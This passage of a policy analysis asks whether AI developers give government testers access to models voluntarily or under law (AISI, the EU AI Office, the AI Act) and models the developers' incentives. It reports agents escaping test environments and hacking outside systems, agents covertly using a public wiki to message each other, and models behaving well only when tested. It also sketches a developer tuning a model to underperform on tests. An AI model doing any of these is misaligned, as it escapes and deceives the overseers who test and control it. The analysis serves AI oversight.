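American workplace safety has an arrangement between these two. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers, also funds a free consultation service, aimed mainly at smaller businesses. State agencies and universities supply the consultants, who don't issue citations or propose fines. The consultants ordinarily keep the employer's name and their findings from OSHA's inspectors.

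An employer who asks for a visit must agree beforehand to correct any serious hazard, such as an unguarded saw, by a deadline worked out with the consultant. An employer who refuses, or who misses the deadline without an extension, loses the protection, because the consultant must then refer the hazard for enforcement. If workers are in imminent danger, the employer must remove the danger immediately.

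This doesn't bring p1 down to p0, since a consultant may find a hazard that no inspector would have found. But the employer can avoid a fine by fixing the hazard, so the loss is usually no more than the cost of the repair. A saw guard costs little, but a new ventilation system might cost more than a small firm can afford, and its owner might prefer not to ask for a consultant.

Employers have used the service for decades, so a duty to act on bad findings doesn't deter every employer. Their use of it doesn't show how many would come forward without that duty, or whether those who stay away have the worst hazards. An AI tester could copy the arrangement by testing confidentially and referring a model to a regulator only if the developer released it without fixing a serious flaw.

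### Whether AI developers would behave like pilots or factories

Factories seem the better comparison for AI developers, which are also companies, but the factories' openness seems to depend partly on inspectors who can enter without the company's permission. AISI can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so p0 may be close to zero until launch. The part of the environmental evidence that most supports judging therefore applies least well to pre-deployment testing.

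NASA's methods don't transfer easily either. NASA could keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but a tester couldn't conceal which company had built Kestrel, the invented model from earlier. A law could still bar the use of the findings, as in the proposals to separate the tester from the judge. The FAA's failure in 1975 suggests that developers would trust such a bar more if they dealt with a body that had no power to punish them. Developers might be less suspicious than pilots were, but they would also have more money at stake.

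A more basic difference is that pilots feared punishment, whereas a developer has at least as much to fear from the remedy. The FAA's 1975 rules waived discipline but not "corrective or remedial action". Pilots had almost nothing to lose from this, since the remedy was typically a corrected chart or a resurfaced runway that somebody else paid for. The remedy for a dangerous model may be a delayed launch, which the developer would pay for itself, so an amnesty from fines would leave most of L in place. The workplace service is closer to AI because employers pay for their own repairs, although few repairs cost as much as a delayed launch could.

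Exceptions to a promise not to punish would also do more damage in AI testing than in aviation. Aviation regulators can exclude accidents from their promises and lose little information, because investigators will usually hear of a crash anyway. An exception for the gravest AI capabilities would cover what an outsider might not discover without the developer's help.

A pilot knows what happened before deciding whether to report it, but a developer hands over a whole model before anyone knows what the testers will find. The developer therefore can't report minor problems and hide serious ones. The closest it could come is to withhold the version without safeguards or send the model late.

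AISI also relies on far fewer sources than NASA does. NASA will still hear about most dangerous runways if one pilot in ten stops reporting, but AISI loses early access to a third of the most important models if one of the three leading developers stops sharing. An average over hundreds of companies doesn't show what Anthropic or OpenAI would do, and losing access to either one's models would matter more than how companies behave on average.

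The leniency bargain may carry over best, because a late discovery is naturally more expensive for a developer than an early one. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on is usually worse than postponing a launch, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. Suppose sharing Kestrel early brings a 90% chance of a delay costing £40 million, while withholding it brings a 50% chance of a forced withdrawal costing £200 million. The expected losses are £36 million and £100 million, so the developer should share, even with a tester that can rule against it.

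That calculation assumes that the tester is good enough to find the problem after launch and that the government is willing to withdraw a popular product. The United States has shown that it can do this. Britain could order a withdrawal only from its own market. If that cost the developer £50 million rather than £200 million, the expected loss from withholding Kestrel would fall to £25 million, and the developer would do better to wait.

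## Whether access required by law removes the tradeoff or moves it

In the British version of the last example, Kestrel's developer expected to lose £11 million more by sharing the model early than by holding it back. If Parliament made access compulsory and fined developers £20 million for refusing, the developer would share it. The developer couldn't refuse unnoticed, because a tester that knows a model exists can easily tell whether it has access. A large enough fine would therefore largely settle whether developers share their models.

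The developer still has to decide how much help to give with the testing, and a fine for refusing has little effect on that.

### Why a developer might stop at the legal minimum

In the earlier example, sharing was worth 15 to the developer, and an adverse ruling would mean a loss of 200. Suppose 3 of the 15 come from help that no law requires, such as weekly calls between the testers and the developer's engineers. The calls make the testing more useful to the developer, but they also raise the chance of an adverse ruling from 0.04 to 0.10. The expected loss therefore rises by 12, from 8 to 20. This is more than the 3 gained from the calls, so the developer gives the tester only what the law requires.

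In general, a developer gives an extra piece of access when

extra benefit > extra cost + (rise in the chance of an adverse ruling) × L

Here the extra cost is zero, so the calls are worthwhile only if a ruling would cost less than 50. The fine for refusing is not part of this inequality because the developer avoids it either way. The table compares four arrangements, with a fine of 100 where access is compulsory.

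| Arrangement | Net gain from full help | Net gain from basic access | Net gain from refusing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, no rulings (L = 0) | 15 − 4 = 11 | 12 − 4 = 8 | 0 | Gives full help |
| Voluntary access, binding rulings (L = 200) | 15 − 4 − 20 = −9 | 12 − 4 − 8 = 0 | 0 | Gives basic access or refuses |
| Mandated access, binding rulings (L = 200) | −9 | 0 | −100 | Gives basic access |
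| Mandated access, no rulings (L = 0) | 11 | 8 | −100 | Gives full help |

The last row shows a mandate without adjudication, which is roughly what the Hawley–Blumenthal bill proposes in the United States. The developer can't refuse, and it has no reason to be unhelpful once it has agreed. Bad publicity would make little difference. If an embarrassing report meant a loss of 20 for the developer, the calls would add only 1.2 to its expected losses. The drawback is that nobody could stop a dangerous launch.

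All of this assumes that the judge allows a model unless tests show it to be dangerous. A law could instead require the developer to show that the model is safe, as drug regulators do. Suppose a judge with only the minimum access blocks 15% of models for lack of evidence, and a judge with the developer's full help blocks 10%. The extra help then cuts the developer's expected loss from 30 to 20, so the developer would want to offer it. This may be the best way to get both deep access and binding rulings, but it would delay some harmless models, and AISI has doubted that anyone can yet show a model to be safe.

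### What a law would struggle to demand

A law can make a developer announce a launch 30 days ahead, but by then the developer may have known for months roughly what the model could do. AISI's tests of Mythos 5 were thorough partly because Anthropic sent copies while the model was still in training.

A law can also require a developer to hand over any version of a model it has. But someone has to make a helpful-only version first, and a developer facing a binding ruling might decide its own researchers could manage without one.

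Internal records have a similar weakness. Testers can demand a report only if an engineer wrote it, and the American subpoenas of 2026 had already given developers a reason to write less down. A law can also oblige engineers to answer questions, but the most valuable tip is often about something the testers didn't know to ask about.

### What the EU has been able to demand since August 2026

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States in writing powers of this kind into law. Its AI Act gives them to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through its AI Office. The powers cover general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. They took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

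Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents it has to keep and for anything else needed to check compliance. If those aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult a board of member states, and its request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

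Under Article 93, the Commission may require the developer to reduce such a risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access or sends misleading information, on purpose or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

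The AI Office is therefore an adjudicator with mandated access, and that access looks deep on paper. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the European Commission may ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set how fast the model must respond and make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests.

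AISI asked for several of these things in 2024 and had to rely on goodwill to get them. The regulation also forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which the Commission could interpret as requiring safeguards to be turned off. The regulation doesn't mention a helpful-only version, but evaluators who have the weights could train the refusals out of the model themselves.

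The EU AI Office would need enough staff to evaluate the models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

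The Commission may have trouble hiring private evaluators, though. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The firms that know the latest models best are often the ones that developers have paid to test them.

### Whether the EU can test a model before its release

The wording of the EU AI Act makes it doubtful that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reported that it can. Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of that term excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. On a plain reading, the Commission therefore has no right to test a model until about the time it is released, when pre-deployment testing is over.

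The Commission can act earlier under the July regulation, which lets it order urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", if it sees signs of a breach and a risk of serious damage. So it may be able to block a model that it has no clear right to test. It would need evidence from another source, such as the developer's documents, a whistleblower or a report by AISI.

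That last possibility matters to AISI because a developer deciding whether to send it a model now has to consider what the Commission might do with the findings, even if Britain gives AISI no powers. OpenAI sent AISI GPT-6 Astra about a month after the EU powers began, so this risk hasn't put every developer off.

The EU's Code of Practice partly fills the gap before release. Developers can show compliance with the Act by signing the code or by other means. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

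Practice has fallen well short of this. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, a couple of months after Anthropic signed the code. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules, so the comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. But it suggests that specifying a testing period in a code doesn't by itself lengthen testing.

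### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, was dealing with the office at the time.

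*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests, with questions about safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office. This would fit the leniency bargain described earlier, since companies that talk voluntarily may expect gentler treatment.

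Informal contact with the AI Office seems not to have spared OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for long. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

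If that report is right, this is the closest real case yet to the depth example. Two developers shared documents with the AI Office, which could punish them, and it thought they had shared too little. But the AI Office might have thought so however open they had been, and outsiders don't know what the documents contained.

Lawyers told The Next Web that the Act doesn't cover this kind of testing because it exempts research. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also broken into three companies during a test. A developer that wanted to resist required access could cite the research exemption.

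OpenAI's handling of another incident shows that a reporting duty can leave the timing of reports unclear. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen writes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The company filed a report, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when it arrived.

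Regnier also reminded reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. As far as is publicly known, it has not done any of these or used Article 92 to demand access to a model.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

The Mythos models allow a rough comparison between voluntary access in Britain and access under European law. AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its results in April 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that, at that point, Germany's cybersecurity agency had discussed the model with Anthropic but couldn't test it. The Decoder got no answer when it asked whether the EU's AI Office had access.

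Anthropic then declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once the AI Office's powers began in August. In June the American export order cut off ENISA's access, though some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs to the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

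ENISA got access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported. AISI had received copies of the model before its launch. But the EU's legal powers were less than six weeks old, and the American order had disrupted the months in between, so the gap doesn't show that legal powers work worse than voluntary access.

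It isn't clear that the power to demand access had much to do with the outcome. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), which sounds like an agreement rather than a demand. The threat of a demand may still have helped, because a developer that expects an order in October has good reason to grant access voluntarily in September. Washington's apparent policy of making allies wait may also explain the outcome.

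Anthropic gave the model to ENISA, which has no power to restrict AI models. As far as anyone has said, it did not give the model to the AI Office. We would expect this if the case for separating the tester from the judge is right. But ENISA was the natural body to test a model known for hacking, and nothing public suggests that it has to keep its findings from the Commission. OpenAI had also offered the Commission access to a new model before August, knowing that the Commission would soon have enforcement powers.

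Narayan's claim that no country outside the United States had obtained unreleased models through a statute still seems to hold. ENISA received Mythos 5 after its release, and apparently by agreement. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor AISI had.

### When platforms resisted a legal right to data

Companies have had longer to resist another European law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 40 requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. This data is easier to hand over than an unreleased AI model.

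The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. It found that X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data automatically and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. In December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings, it fined X €120 million for these restrictions on researchers and for two other breaches, which concerned its blue ticks and its archive of advertisements.

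Researchers also went to court themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research group, data about the German federal election on 23 February. X contested the order, and the election was over before the courts had settled the dispute. A year later a Berlin appeal court ruled for the same group in a separate case, about Hungary's election in April 2026. Researchers were eventually able to enforce their legal right, but too late to follow the German campaign as it happened.

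Companies can also hinder access without refusing it outright. In October 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. Companies have also been slow to answer the Commission itself. Its preliminary view in one investigation is that the shopping platform Temu failed to comply with several requests for information about its business and IT systems, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

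AI testers would be in a stronger position than the researchers were, because a regulator, unlike a university, can impose fines itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been far more willing to work with testers than X was with researchers. Still, platforms gave only partial data when the law required them to share it, which is close to what we would expect for models based on the depth example.

### Which kinds of access a statute could specify

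Charnock and colleagues try to describe access precisely enough for developers, testers and governments to agree on what "appropriate" means. They propose three levels of access and match them to the Code of Practice's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
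| AL1, black-box | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | See some of the model's internal workings and train it on their own examples | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3, white-box | See and change its internal workings in full | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

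Black-box access can be more useful than it sounds, because the paper counts helpful-only versions, copies from different stages of training and the model's written reasoning as part of it. But asking questions can cover only a tiny part of what a model might do, and the results depend heavily on the evaluators' skill at asking. With grey-box access, evaluators can see the probability that a model gives to each possible next word, so they can estimate how likely it is to produce a dangerous answer without waiting for one to appear. White-box access lets them alter the model's internal state, which can expose abilities that no question would reveal.

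In the last row of the table, the paper suggests the deepest access for cases where the release depends on the test results. Developers have the most reason to hold back in those cases, so a tester that issued binding rulings couldn't rely on them to volunteer the access it needed most. This is a good argument for requiring that access by law.

A statute could specify much of this access, and there it could clearly do better than voluntary arrangements have. A court could tell whether evaluators had received the weights, word probabilities and safety filter outputs, and how much time they had been given. A law that gave testers 20 business days with the final safeguards would fix the worst weakness in the voluntary record, since AISI couldn't finish checking GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 before they launched.

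It would also delay every launch by about four weeks, or longer if the testers found something and the developer had to change the safeguards. The paper notes that a model may change so much in 20 days that the testers end up with the wrong version. A law could forbid changes during the test, or give testers a shorter second look at whatever had changed.

Information is harder to specify. At the comprehensive level, evaluators would get full internal test reports, records of attempts to break the safeguards and details of how the developer chose its training data. A statute can list these documents, but it can't ensure that developers write them candidly. A developer's lawyers might also treat any list as complete, and a tester who needed something else would then have to wait for an amendment.

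Deep access also creates risks for the developer that are unrelated to rulings. An evaluator might leak a weakness in the safeguards or work out trade secrets from the model's internal numbers. Charnock and colleagues think that on-site testing, temporary accounts and similar precautions can probably manage these risks. If they are right, a government could lower c, what the developer loses by sharing, and get somewhat deeper access without compelling anyone.

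### Developers based abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer can avoid the Act's requirements by keeping a model off that market. Anthropic has so far released its Mythos models only to selected partners, so it might have been able to leave out European partners.

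A developer's option to leave limits what any country can threaten. Suppose a developer earns £150 million a year in profit from Britain, and Parliament sets a fine of £600 million for refusing access. The developer could leave Britain and lose £150 million a year instead. The fine might still work if leaving would damage the developer's business elsewhere, but a larger fine would add no pressure. The EU can credibly demand more because it can close off a much bigger market.

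The developer's own government can be a bigger obstacle. If the AI Office had already held its powers in June 2026 and had demanded access to Mythos 5 just after the American export order, Anthropic would have had to break either American or European law. It would presumably have obeyed the American government, which could shut it down. A British statute would have the same problem, because fines can persuade a developer to give access but can't persuade the White House to allow it.

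The US government might also retaliate. Less than a month after the Commission fined X, it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. European officials would probably remember that when considering whether to recall an American model.

### Courts and delay

A developer can challenge an order. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act and can change the fines, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a copy of the Act's explanatory notes. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can then examine the file.

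These are sensible protections for a company facing a large penalty, but new models appear much faster than judgments do. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months. If a dispute over access took as long as the case against X, the court would rule on a model that few people still used.

A challenge in the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend a decision, and the Commission's interim powers could stop a launch quickly, so delay hurts whichever side needs the answer sooner. If the model is already on sale, the developer can argue because delay does it little harm. If the law forbids release until the testers have had their 20 days, the developer will want to hand over everything as soon as possible.

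### Preparing a model for the test

A developer that wants advice wants accurate results, because it gains little from being misled about its own product. Once the results can block a launch, the developer gains from favorable results even if they are inaccurate.

Much of what a developer would do to pass the test would be useful, such as strengthening its safeguards. But Kestrel's developer might train the model to do worse on simulated company networks like the ones in the test, while it stayed just as dangerous on real ones. Its score would fall from six break-ins to four, below the threshold, but nobody would be safer. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

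AISI has warned that AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and a model may learn to behave well during tests without any instruction from its developer.

Testers have some defences besides a ban on logging. Those with the weights can retrain a model to see whether a missing ability comes back, and they can compare the version they tested with the one on sale. These checks don't yet give certainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an audit of a developer could provide. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The lowest is about as good as the best current practice.

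A mandate would therefore bring in more models, but each result would deserve more suspicion than one from a developer that had asked for help. The AI Office does have one useful source of information that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. Mätzler notes that it has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and an engineer could use it to report that somebody had tuned Kestrel for the test. This raises p0, the term in the participation condition for the chance that the problem comes out anyway.

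### Judging models that are already public

Testers don't need a developer's cooperation or a legal right of access to evaluate a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone could download the models' weights, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test them. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

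CAISI was much blunter about DeepSeek than it has been in public about the American developers that give it early access. This supports the worry that testers go easy on their partners, since CAISI had no access to lose by criticizing DeepSeek. But CAISI also had a mandate to promote American technology, which could explain the difference equally well.

With open weights, a tester can remove the safeguards and take as long as it likes. A government could let AISI or CAISI issue formal rulings on such models now without endangering any agreement about them. But the rulings would come after release, when people may have copied the weights thousands of times and no order could recall them. A ruling would then be useful mostly as a warning to hospitals, banks and anyone else the model could be used against.

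Testers can buy an account to use a closed model that is on public sale, such as Fable 5. The developer might ban the account for misuse, but a ruling could still lead to the model's withdrawal. For a model that isn't on public sale, such as Mythos 5, testers need the developer's consent or a law that covers it.
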